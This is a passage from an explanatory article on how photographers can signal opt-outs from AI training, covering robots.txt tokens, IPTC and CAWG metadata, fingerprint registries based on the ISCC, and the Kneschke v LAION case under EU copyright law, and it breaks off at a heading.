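Keller and Thomson limit the train-ai label to generative models, meaning models that people use to produce synthetic content or that a company offers for that purpose. They expressly exclude models for classification, ranking or scoring. Their definition also excludes training a model that could do generative tasks but performs only non-generative ones. Much of what developers do with photographs falls into these excluded groups.

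EU copyright law uses the much wider category of text and data mining, which covers any automated analysis that aims to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Under that wording, it does not matter whether the resulting model can generate images.

| What a company does with the footbridge photo | Does train-ai=n refuse it? | Is it text and data mining on the EU wording? |
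|---|---|---|
| Trains an image generator | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a chatbot that describes pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a classifier that recognises bridges | No | Yes |
| Trains a model like CLIP that matches pictures with captions | No | Yes |
| Runs a finished CLIP model to see whether the caption fits, as LAION did | No | Yes |

The fifth row also falls outside ai-use, because CLIP only scores image-text pairs and generates nothing. LAION could therefore have checked all the images in its dataset without going against any `train-ai=n` or `ai-use=n`, although its list later supplied the training data for an image generator. A developer who trained a generator on the listed images would go against any `train-ai=n` that applied to them.

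The matcher in the fourth row is a harder case than the table suggests. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of a CLIP model to interpret the user's prompt. Once a matcher is part of an image generator, it's hard to argue that it performs only non-generative tasks, but its developer may have trained it years before anyone built the generator. The definition depends on a model's use, which can change after training. Keller and Thomson's draft doesn't resolve this, but it includes a passage, still under discussion, that would require companies to pass on the preferences attached to training data when they distribute a model. That might help, since people who build a generator from an older matcher would at least know which owners had refused.

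The narrow definition is fairly new. In 2025 the IETF group's vocabulary had one category for AI training and another for generative AI training. Members also discussed a category covering all automated processing. According to the group's published notes from a July 2025 design meeting in London (IETF, 2025), one member argued that this category was important because it would not depend on differences between national laws. Another worried that owners who refused all automated processing would also block non-commercial uses that were probably good. Both concerns are reasonable. Few photographers who object to image generators want to obstruct a museum's cataloguing software or a spam filter. But some also object to face recognition, another non-generative use, and they can't express that objection with the current labels.

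The narrow label could weaken the legal position of the photographer in Lyon. Suppose a company in France trains a classifier on her photo, and she has written only `train-ai=n`. The company could argue that she reserved her rights only against generative training, so the EU's general exception still covers the classifier. A court might read her refusal more generously, but the label's definition would support the company. Keller and Thomson avoid the legal question by stating that a preference does not affect copyright exceptions. An early proposal to the group, IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), was blunter and excluded any use that the law explicitly allows. Under either approach, `train-ai=n` would not require a research organisation that relies on its own EU exception, as LAION does, to change its position.

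### The __usage_ai-training token

Kelley's proposal drops the new rule and uses only robots.txt lines that crawlers already understand. In Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an owner writes an ordinary group but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group refuses AI training for the whole site except the press kit. Kelley adopts the working group's definition of AI training, so this signal doesn't cover classifiers or caption matchers either. According to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026), some crawlers match names loosely, and the double underscore at the start of the token makes it unlikely that one of them will mistake the token for its own name.

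The design has a practical advantage over Content-Usage. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that Google's robots.txt software discards any line it doesn't recognise, and would discard a Content-Usage line until Google changed the software. Robots.txt readers can already handle a group under an unfamiliar name, because they all have to skip groups for other crawlers. The token also solves the problem with the photographer's CCBot and GPTBot group, because companies look up her preference in a separate group, so she doesn't have to repeat it for each crawler she has named.

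Allow and Disallow mean something different in this group, however. Elsewhere in robots.txt, `Allow: /press-kit/` lets a crawler fetch the files, but under the token it expresses a preference in favour of training on them. The group has no effect on fetching, so a crawler whose operator respects the token may still request every page and picture on the site. The token would therefore not reduce the load on Terence Eden's overloaded server.

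Under Kelley's draft, a general group for all crawlers never counts as a match for the token. A site that has not added the new group has therefore expressed no preference about training, even if its robots.txt has banned every crawler from every page for years. Owners who thought such a ban already refused training will have to add the group. Kessler notes that when companies buy scraped data from others, a supplier's assurance that it respects robots.txt now covers crawling but not training.

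### Four pledges

Three of the four companies published announcements on 30 October, and Kelley wrote to the working group's mailing list the same day on behalf of the fourth, Anthropic.

| Company | When it will honour the token |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | In 2027; its crawler documentation gives early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Work has started; no date |

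OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and limits it to training foundational generative models. It makes no promise about pictures OpenAI has already collected. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post that gives the Google date, and *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the Microsoft date. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Kelley's message that Anthropic "has already started implementing support". In early November, none of the four companies had said it was reading the token.

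The four companies make up a large part of the AI industry but a smaller part of image generation. Stability AI and Midjourney, best known for their image generators, are not among them, and neither is Common Crawl, which found the links for LAION-5B. OpenAI has encouraged other developers to join. In the experiments described earlier, GPTBot and ClaudeBot stayed out of sites that banned them, which is some reason to trust their operators here. As with Google-Extended, though, site owners can't confirm from server logs that a company has kept its promise.

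The token has no official standing. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and Cooper counts more than 1,000 individual submissions a year. Kelley revised the text on 16 November, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026), and the working group may adopt it, merge it into Illyes and Thomson's draft or do nothing. Cooper thinks this may not matter much, because site owners will write whatever the biggest companies read, and the token could become the usual way to refuse training whatever happens with the standards. That seems likely to me for text publishers, who deal with these four companies all the time.

 

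### Search, grounding and Google-Extended

Kelley's token covers only training, so an owner can't use it to refuse ai-use or to allow search. Cooper finds the missing search preference notable because Google and Microsoft, which together handle nearly all web searches, could have made "search yes, training no" easy to express. Cooper also observes that the industry's attention has moved from training to how models use web pages when they answer a question. In this process, usually called grounding, the software looks up pages and gives them to the model as material for its answer.

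At Google, a refusal under the shared token would also affect grounding. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* presents Google-Extended as a control over training, but PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that it covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers. Google plans to treat a refusal under the shared token as a ban on Google-Extended, unless the owner's robots.txt mentions Google-Extended separately. A photographer who only wanted to keep her work out of training would thus also remove it from the sources that the Gemini apps draw on.

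She could add a group that explicitly allows Google-Extended, and Google would follow that instead. But Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, and Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse only training. To regain her visibility in Gemini, she would have to give up her refusal.

Microsoft lets site owners refuse training and still allow Copilot, its AI assistant, to cite their sites. Another setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service it sells to other firms. Owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, the stricter preference would apply instead. If a page allowed training but its site refused it, Microsoft would treat the page as open to training, while a company following the working group's draft would not.

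Microsoft will also stop honoring the NoArchive and NoCache tags for training and grounding on 1 March 2027. Site owners have used these tags since 2023 to limit what its AI products do with their pages. If Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site before then, it disregards all the old tags there, so an owner who converts only a few pages at first loses the old tags' protection on the rest.

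### TDMRep, the earlier alternative

European publishers had a protocol of their own before the working group existed. TDMRep, short for TDM Reservation Protocol, came from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body for the web, which published the final version in 2024. Like Kelley's draft, it isn't an official standard. Its designers built it around the EU's rule on rights reservations. An owner places a small file named tdmrep.json in a fixed folder on the site:

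```
[
  {
    "location": "/photos/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1
  }
]
```

The value 1 reserves the right to text and data mining for everything under that path, and 0 means the owner does not reserve it. The owner can also send the value in the HTTP header or put it in a page's code, and can add a link to a policy with licence terms. The reservation's main legal attraction for the photographer is that it covers all text and data mining, including the classifier and the caption matcher that `train-ai=n` misses.

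AI companies object that TDMRep can contradict robots.txt. A site's robots.txt may admit every crawler while its tdmrep.json reserves all rights, so a company can follow one file and still disregard the other. TDMRep's backers reply that robots.txt controls whether a crawler may fetch a page, while TDMRep controls whether anyone may mine it. A photographer who wants to appear in search results has good reason to allow fetching and refuse mining.

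The backers have the stronger argument, and the AI companies now seem to accept the distinction between crawling and training, since Kelley's token also lets an owner admit a crawler but refuse training. The objection still has some force when two signals cover the same use. If the photographer uses the token to allow training on her press pictures but reserves the whole site in tdmrep.json, she has given developers contradictory instructions for those pictures. Each new protocol adds more possible combinations, which is one reason the European Commission has been choosing among the protocols.

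### The footbridge photo and its copy

The photographer can add the token to her existing file without changing the lines she already has:

```
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Search crawlers may still fetch the footbridge photo and show it in results. From February 2027 Microsoft should leave it out of generative training, and Google should do the same later that year. GPTBot stays out of /photos/ as before, apart from the press pictures. For those, her old group allows GPTBot while the new one disallows training. The natural reading is that OpenAI may fetch the pictures but not train on them, though Sasson notes that OpenAI hasn't explained which rule applies when the two conflict. She should copy the Allow line into the new group only if she is happy for companies to train on her press pictures.

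Like any robots.txt rule, the new group covers only its own host, so a separate image host would need its own. Even on one host, a rule for /portfolio/ covers the page showing the footbridge but not the picture file if its address is under /photos/. TheDropTimes looked for this kind of gap in Drupal, a popular program for running websites. It found that publishers can record licence terms for each photo, but the documented tools don't turn those records into token rules.

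For the copy on the social platform, only the platform's robots.txt counts. If that file has no token group, companies have no preference to consult. If it has one that allows training, perhaps because the platform sells data to AI developers, it expresses a preference in favour of training on her photo, although she never agreed. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server. A developer would therefore be mistaken to treat the platform's permission as hers.

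Illyes and Thomson's rule on conflicts could in principle help her. Several parties can make statements about the same work, and one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. But the rule applies to an "asset", which they define as a digital file or stream of data, and the platform's copy is a different file from the one on her site, at a different address. A developer who downloads only the platform's copy never sees her refusal, and would have to recognise that both files show the same picture to connect them. Illyes and Thomson mention registries and preferences inside the file as possible additions, but their draft defines neither.

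## Opt-outs carried by the image file or held in a registry

Since 2023, photographers have been able to write an opt-out into a metadata field of the image file. A newer method puts the opt-out in a signed record. Because many programs delete metadata, the European Commission has also studied a registry that would recognise an image by its content.

### The Data Mining property

Newspapers and picture agencies have long used IPTC's metadata fields for captions, credits and copyright notices. In September 2023 the PLUS Coalition, an international group that standardises information about image rights, published a field called Data Mining, and IPTC added it to its own photo standard the next month. Photographers' lack of control over robots.txt is one reason to put the signal in the file. IPTC and PLUS's *A Proposal for Communicating Data Mining Rights* gives another, which is that much of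 what a publisher shows belongs to agencies and freelancers and is not the publisher's to give away.

According to IPTC (2023), the field takes one of nine values. Each is a web address in a vocabulary kept by PLUS, and the table shows only the part of the address that differs. The last two columns show how each value applies to two uses that `train-ai=n` does not opt out of.

| Value (after "DMI-") | Meaning | Refuses training a bridge classifier? | Refuses LAION's caption check? |
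|---|---|---|---|
| UNSPECIFIED | No prohibition defined | No | No |
| ALLOWED | Data mining allowed | No | No |
| PROHIBITED-GENAIMLTRAINING | No training of generative AI | No | No |
| PROHIBITED-AIMLTRAINING | No training of any AI or machine-learning model | Yes | No |
| PROHIBITED-EXCEPTSEARCHENGINEINDEXING | Only search engines may mine the picture | Yes | Yes |
| PROHIBITED | No data mining | Yes | Yes |
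| PROHIBITED-SEECONSTRAINT | Prohibited, with details in a text field | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |
| PROHIBITED-SEEEMBEDDEDRIGHTSEXPR | Prohibited, with details in a coded rights statement in the file | Depends on the statement | Depends on the statement |
| PROHIBITED-SEELINKEDRIGHTSEXPR | Prohibited, with details in a coded rights statement elsewhere | Depends on the statement | Depends on the statement |

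The search-engine value suits the Lyon photographer best. It lets public search engines mine a picture in order to find its address and lead people there, and it prohibits every other use. Unfortunately, Camera Bits, whose program Photo Mechanic offers the field as a drop-down menu, lists the other eight values in its description and omits this one. She could still write it with ExifTool, a free command-line program. Her file would then contain this line, with the address of the vocabulary in place of "[PLUS]":

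```
<plus:DataMining>[PLUS]/DMI-PROHIBITED-EXCEPTSEARCHENGINEINDEXING</plus:DataMining>
```

A file can hold only one value, as IPTC's *PLUS publishes draft standard for image data mining restrictions* specifies. An owner with more particular wishes has to put them in the text field:

```
<plus:DataMining>[PLUS]/DMI-PROHIBITED-SEECONSTRAINT</plus:DataMining>
<plus:OtherConstraints>
  <rdf:Alt>
    <rdf:li xml:lang="x-default">Museums may mine this picture for cataloguing.</rdf:li>
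  </rdf:Alt>
</plus:OtherConstraints>
```

A simple download script can't act on that sentence. A language model could interpret it, but the developer would have to pay to run the model on every such picture, and skipping them all would be easier.

IPTC and PLUS warn that national law may override the value of the Data Mining field, and that the absence of a prohibition does not imply permission. In a 2026 check of news sites, IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* found the field in 46 of 6,766 images, or 0.7%.

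### A refusal inside a signed record

Anyone with a metadata editor can change the Data Mining field without leaving a trace. A digital signature makes tampering detectable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signed records, called manifests, about images, audio and video. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists what a manifest may contain, including the camera or AI tool that produced the picture, the time of signing and the signer's identity. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in October 2023 Leica sold the first consumer camera that writes manifests, and Adobe's programs can add them too.

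To sign a picture, a program computes a hash from it, a short code that changes if the data changes. It stores the hash in the manifest with statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's certificate, much as a browser does for a website.

C2PA's standard originally included an assertion about AI training. The coalition dropped it in version 2.0, and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) took it over and released version 1.1 in May 2025, as Quinn recounts. CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* lets the owner answer separately for four uses. The photographer's entries might read:

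```
"cawg.data_mining": { "use": "constrained", "constraint_info": "Search indexing only" },
"cawg.ai_inference": { "use": "notAllowed" },
"cawg.ai_training": { "use": "notAllowed" },
"cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
```

The third possible answer is "allowed", and an owner may leave out any of the four lines. This is more flexible than the Data Mining field, which holds a single value, but "constrained" has the same weakness as the accompanying text field there because the explanation is in ordinary language. An owner who uses several signals also has to keep them consistent. A draft by PLUS matches its plain "Prohibited" to "notAllowed" for data mining in the older C2PA version of the assertion, and to a reservation of 1 in TDMRep.

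*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that a program checking the signature can detect tampering with the manifest, and changes to the rest of the file except in a range of data that the signature leaves out. The paper proposes extending the protection to all other metadata in the file. Until that happens, somebody might be able to change the photographer's Data Mining field from prohibited to allowed without invalidating her signature.

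A signature also does not show who owns the copyright. Suppose the client who posted the footbridge photo had first signed the copy with the client's own certificate and set all four uses to "allowed". A checking program would correctly report a valid signature from the client, but it could not detect that the client had no right to permit training. A camera's signature has the same limit, because the photographer may have sold the rights or taken the picture for an employer.

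A signature also can't show that a manifest once existed. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and the remaining file looks like one that nobody ever signed.

Hardly anyone uses the assertion. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* found it at one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself, on four images. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, puts the worldwide total at fewer than 50 signed images. Bitkom also objects that a signing requirement could force creators to link their personal identity to their work. That could endanger someone who documents protests in a dictatorship, though it would matter little to a photographer who already publishes under her own name.

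JPEG Trust, a framework by the committee behind the JPEG image format, may also come to carry opt-outs. Bitkom reported in January 2026 that the version with opt-outs was still in development, and expected it to store assertions like CAWG's in the image's metadata. The opt-outs would then also be lost when that metadata is stripped. Bitkom adds that a standard confined to JPEG files would not cover other image formats, text, audio or video. Its account isn't entirely reliable here, since Bitkom reports both that members have experience with JPEG Trust's new version and that nobody uses it yet.

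### Who strips metadata

In 2016 IPTC uploaded pictures with metadata to 15 social media platforms and checked how much of it remained. Ten removed at least some of it from pictures downloaded to a desktop computer, according to Wetpixel's *IPTC releases study about metadata stripping*, and only Behance, Adobe's portfolio site, kept everything. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* suggests that some of this was accidental. Certain sites lost the metadata only when they rescaled the picture, and IPTC's managing director thought the platforms' own testers might not have noticed.

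Facebook also wrote its own codes into the files. IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata* found that one code, in the Instructions field, appeared to stay the same even when another user uploaded the picture again. Facebook has not documented the code's purpose. A platform that can add a lasting code to a picture could presumably leave the owner's copyright notice in place.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, the most recent test of social platforms, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded pictures and videos from ten AI tools, with standard signals of their origin, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads as AI-generated and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The study didn't cover photographs or opt-outs, but the result probably applies to them too, because a platform that discards a C2PA manifest also discards any CAWG refusal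 inside it.

News sites strip metadata too, which matters because a scraper may well find an agency photographer's work there. IPTC now checks hundreds of these sites every month. On 1 November 2026, its *Metawatch* (2026) examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers and found IPTC metadata in 9.9% of the images and a C2PA manifest in 0.54%. It found no IPTC metadata in any of the images from 377 of the publishers. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares the September results with a 2018 study by IMATAG, a company that tracks images. The share of images with no embedded metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%, while the share with a credit or copyright notice hardly changed, going from 8% to 7.7%.

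Individual publishers changed a great deal between IMATAG's 2019 update and 2026:

| Publisher | Images with a credit, 2019 | Images with a credit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0% | 95% |
| Le Monde | 55% | 88% |
| Les Echos | 6% | 80% |
| Washington Post | 31% | 0% |
| El País | 4% | 0% |
| The Guardian | 3% | 0% |

The falls are more trustworthy than the rises because IMATAG sampled every image wider than 400 pixels, while IPTC takes only each article's main picture, which is the most likely to keep its credit. USA Today's rise is still real, because IMATAG sampled its main pictures too and found no credits. Over IPTC's first four runs in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

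These figures overstate how often publishers strip metadata, to an unknown degree, because IPTC sees only the published file and can't tell whether the publisher deleted the metadata or never had any. IPTC believes photographers and agencies had almost certainly embedded it.

### Picture agencies against technology companies

The European Commission is consulting on which opt-out signals AI companies should have to recognise. CEPIC (2026), the association of picture agencies, asked it to include IPTC metadata. CEPIC argues that the Commission need not wait for a new system because this one already works, having carried rights information with pictures through the news, photography and licensing trades for more than 20 years.

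The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, wants the Commission to leave such metadata out. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, it argues that platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, that anyone can alter what remains, and that a camera's signature doesn't identify the copyright owner. Also, if a photographer later sells her rights or changes her mind, every copy already in circulation still carries the old metadata.

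CEPIC is right about the trade, where an agency sends a file to a newspaper's picture desk with its metadata intact and both have good reason to keep it. But a scraper collects the version that the newspaper shows to readers, which usually contains no metadata, judging by IPTC's own monthly checks. The age of the standard therefore doesn't help much with scraping.

CCIA's point about outdated answers is sound, and nothing in the file itself can fix that problem. Platforms do strip metadata, but two of the four that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, Instagram and YouTube, belong to CCIA members, so the association is partly describing its own members' choices. CCIA says that keeping metadata would need a disruptive overhaul of the web, but USA Today and Les Echos have managed to keep it on their own sites. A social platform has a harder job, because it must remove a user's location and may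 want to keep a copyright notice, but it could delete some fields and keep others.

The ownership argument applies equally to robots.txt, the one signal that CCIA considers mature enough, since a platform's administrator doesn't own its users' pictures either. A false refusal by a stranger also does less harm than a false permission, because the developer loses only one picture out of billions, while a false permission takes away the owner's control over the picture. A cautious rule would therefore accept a refusal without checking it and require better evidence of a permission.

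Both sides take the stripping of metadata from image files seriously. IPTC and PLUS, which designed an opt-out themselves, conclude that because stripping is routine, an opt-out system does not protect owners well at present. They advised the British government to require opt-in instead.

### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

A registry keeps the refusal outside the file, so stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove it. The best known is the Do Not Train registry, run by Spawning, the company behind ai.txt. Owners list pictures or whole web domains, and developers can check a dataset against the list before they train. The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a US group that campaigns for AI legislation, reports that Hugging Face and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour the registry.

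It is unclear what Stability did with the opt-outs it received. Outsiders have no practical way to tell from a finished image generator which pictures its developer left out, so they would need the company's training records to confirm that it kept its promise.

Bitkom lists several weaknesses in the registry. It depends on a single company and has had outages. Nobody verifies that the person who lists a picture owns it, and owners have to find their pictures by searching a limited collection or using a browser extension. Bitkom also says that checking items one at a time is too slow for web-scale collection, but this seems less serious because a developer could check a whole list of addresses against the registry in one pass before downloading anything.

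Spawning's permissions are tied to where an image is hosted, so the Lyon photographer would also have to find and list the social platform's copy, and do the same again if another user reposted it.

### How a fingerprint matches a resized copy

A registry that recognised the picture itself would spare her that search. It needs a content fingerprint, and the leading open standard for one is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024 as ISO's *International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024). An ISCC has several parts, which Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes. They behave differently when a platform shrinks a picture and removes its metadata:

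| Part | What the software computes it from | The platform's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-code | Title and other descriptive text | Probably different, as the text is gone |
| Semantic-code | The meaning of the content | Probably similar, but other photos of the bridge may be too |
| Content-code | The visible picture | The same or nearly so |
| Data-code | The raw data of the file | Probably different |
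| Instance-code | The exact file, as an integrity check | Different |

The system relies mostly on the content-code. To compute it, the software turns the photo upright, trims plain borders, converts it to shades of grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation also used in JPEG compression, which describes the tiny picture as a sum of wave patterns. The software keeps the strengths of the 64 coarsest patterns, which record the broad layout of light and dark rather than fine detail, and finds their median. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0s, which gives a 64-bit code. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ between their codes.

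Eight patterns are enough to show how this works. The strengths below are invented:

| Picture | Strengths | Median | Code | Differences from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, original | 52, 18, −7, 31, −24, 9, −15, 3 | 6 | 11010100 | 0 |
| Footbridge, resized copy | 50, 19, −6, 30, −23, 5, −15, 6 | 5.5 | 11010001 | 2 |
| A different photo | 10, −30, 44, −12, 27, −5, 16, −20 | 2.5 | 10101010 | 6 |

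Resizing has changed nearly all the strengths a little. The sixth and eighth, which were close to the median, have swapped sides, while the other six have stayed on the same side. In a full 64-bit code, a change of two bits would leave 62 unchanged. Stripping the metadata makes no difference, because the calculation never uses it.

Someone has to decide how many differences still count as a match. A strict limit misses copies that a user has cropped or covered with text, because cropping shifts everything within the small grid. A loose limit catches more of them but also flags unrelated pictures. The scale of that second problem is easy to estimate if one pretends that unrelated pictures have random codes. Half of the 64 bits are ones, because of the median. A random code differs from the photographer's in exactly 2j places when j of her 32 ones have become zeros and j of her 32 zeros have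 become ones. The probability of that is

P(2j) = C(32, j)² / C(64, 32)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities and multiplying by the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B gives the expected number of false matches:

| Differences allowed | False matches for one registered photo | False matches for a million registered photos |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0008 | About 800 |
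| 8 | 4 | 4.2 million |
| 12 | About 2,800 | 2.8 billion |

Real photographs do worse than this because many share a layout, such as a product on a white background or a horizon across the middle. Bitkom makes the same objection to a registry that Liccium, a Dutch company, built on the ISCC. Bitkom calls the method outdated and prone to collisions, and warns that even modest error rates would produce huge numbers of false matches and misses across the web. Wolters Kluwer's contributor is more optimistic and expects the fingerprints to survive compression, cropping and minor edits.

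Both can be right, depending on the limit and the length of the code. The standard allows longer codes, which make chance matches much rarer but take more storage and computation to compare. How loose the limit can be also depends on the consequences of a false match. If a platform uses fingerprints to delete users' uploads, a false match wrongly removes someone's post. A developer filtering training data loses only one picture among billions, so it can use a fairly loose limit. The exception is a plain or very common image, because registering it could exclude thousands of pictures that belong to other people.

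### The European Commission's study

The European Commission put a study of such a registry out to tender in February 2025 and awarded the contract in April, according to its *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop for interested groups. These methods can show what owners and developers want and whether the parts of a registry exist, but they don't measure how often the ISCC would fail on billions of real pictures.

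The study, published in July 2026, found that existing opt-outs are fragmented and often ineffective, and that developers receive contradictory signals. It concluded that an EU registry based on fingerprints would be technically feasible and useful, especially where metadata is missing or unreliable, and it singled out the ISCC. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study recommended starting with a pilot of a central search tool, connected to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations.

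In the proposed design, an owner computes the ISCC, creates a record and attaches the opt-out. A developer obtains the content, computes its ISCC and looks it up in the registry. These steps could be automated, and individuals could fill in a form while agencies upload records in bulk. An owner who changed an opt-out in the registry would change it for every matching copy at once, whereas editing a field inside a file changes only that copy. A second check would let developers skip whole websites before crawling them, much as robots.txt does.

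The registry would not store works, sell licences, decide who owns a picture, or replace existing signals and industry identifiers. Leaving ownership undecided keeps the registry cheaper and simpler, but it does not resolve Bitkom's complaint that anyone could register somebody else's work. If a photographer refused training and her client registered the same photo as "allowed", the registry would need a rule for the conflict. The study discusses procedures for handling disputes.

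STM, the association of scientific publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The second objection is more serious, though it applies to every opt-out signal discussed here. A registry would at least make it harder for a developer to say that the refusal was impossible to find. The British government also considered a do-not-train registry in a 2024 consultation, then shelved the wider opt-out plan that included it. The Greek copyright office, OPI, says in its notice *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* that the Commission will now consider its next steps.

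### Looking up the platform's copy

The copy on the social platform has lost both the Data Mining field and any CAWG assertion. IPTC's warning that a missing opt-out isn't permission still applies, but a warning in a specification doesn't bind anyone, and the developer can't tell from the file who owns the image.

With a fingerprint registry, the developer could learn that the photographer had opted out. She would register the original once. Anyone who later downloaded the platform's copy could compute its code, find that it differed from hers by two bits, and leave the picture out. She wouldn't need to know that the copy existed, and the same entry would cover later reposts. The match might still fail if a client had cropped the footbridge into a narrow banner.

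However, a developer would have to download the picture to compute its code, and downloading is itself an act of copying. The makers of image lists could let later users check before downloading by computing the codes once and publishing them alongside the image addresses, but LAION-5B has no column for such codes.

There is currently no EU registry to search. StandICT.eu's *Kira C. Lemke* lists three companies that use the ISCC to register works or manage rights: Amlet.ai in Italy, Liccium in the Netherlands and Valunode in Estonia. The photographer could register her footbridge photo with one of them today, and the developers who consult that company's database would see her opt-out.

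## Kneschke v LAION and the meaning of machine-readable in EU law

Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, govern whether a company in the European Union may ignore these signals. Courts disagree about which opt-outs count under Article 4, and the leading case concerns a photograph that LAION downloaded while building its dataset.

### Articles 3 and 4

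The *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including a commercial one |
| Which works | Works to which they have lawful access | Works that are lawfully accessible |
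| How long they may keep the copies | As long as the research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |
| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes |

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains the difference. The EU's legislators thought that mining for research would do owners little or no harm, so governments need not arrange compensation. Article 4 serves a much larger group, including companies that may compete with the owners, and it lets owners withdraw their works and then sell permission to mine them. Legislators added this second exception late in the negotiations, after a proposal from the Dutch delegation.

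The opt-out is in Article 4(3). The exception for text and data mining applies only if the owners have not "expressly reserved" the use of their works "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means in the case of content" on the public web.

The words "such as" suggest that a machine-readable signal is only one of several possible forms. Recital 18, a passage in the Directive's preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, is stricter and accepts only machine-readable means for content that is publicly available online. It counts "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service" among those means. Metadata clearly fits because it is written mainly for software, but terms and conditions are ordinary prose written for people. The legislators may have thought that any text on a web page is machine-readable because software can load it, or they may have meant that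 terms qualify only if software can also understand them.

Germany's parliament followed the stricter wording. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 4, accepts an opt-out for online works only if it is machine-readable. Section 60d implements Article 3. *Kneschke v LAION* involves both sections.

### The photograph and the ban on bots

Robert Kneschke is a stock photographer in Berlin who sells pictures through an agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION, which had been set up as an association that July, downloaded one of his pictures from the agency's website for its caption check. Kneschke asked the court to forbid LAION from copying the picture.

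The agency's terms of use prohibited this kind of download. *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the law firm CMS's account of the case, reproduces the clause, which bars visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or anything on it for any purpose. Its examples include downloading, indexing, scraping and caching, but it does not mention text and data mining or AI.

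LAION used the disputed copy to check a caption with a model that someone else had already trained. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) stresses that LAION did not train anything on the picture. The case therefore does not directly cover companies that train image generators, although they would rely on the same exception and face the same opt-out condition.

### The regional court's suggestion

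The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the action on 27 September 2024, relying on the research exception (LG Hamburg, 2024). According to the headnotes in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), an organisation that creates a dataset to publish it free of charge pursues a non-commercial purpose, even if others later use it commercially.

That was enough to decide the case, but the judges also commented on Article 4 in remarks that did not affect the outcome (obiter dicta). They doubted that LAION could have used its general exception, since the agency's terms might well have been a valid opt-out. Language models can process ordinary text, so a ban written in ordinary English could count as machine-readable. The judges also thought it would be inconsistent to let AI companies develop ever better text-reading models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read an owner's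 terms.

That argument is stronger against a large AI company, which has a suitable model and can afford to run it on every site it visits, than against the LAION of 2021, which was a group of volunteers. Anyone can rely on Article 4, including a student with a laptop, and a court that defines "machine-readable" by what the best-equipped company can do holds them all to that standard.

The regional court also considered who can opt out, because the Directive refers to a reservation by the rightholders and Kneschke had not written the agency's terms. The Dutch annotation *Kneschke/LAION* (2025) reports that the judges thought a licence holder could also make a valid reservation. Otherwise, most professional photographers would lose their opt-out on agency sites, because they do not control those sites.

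### The higher court's test

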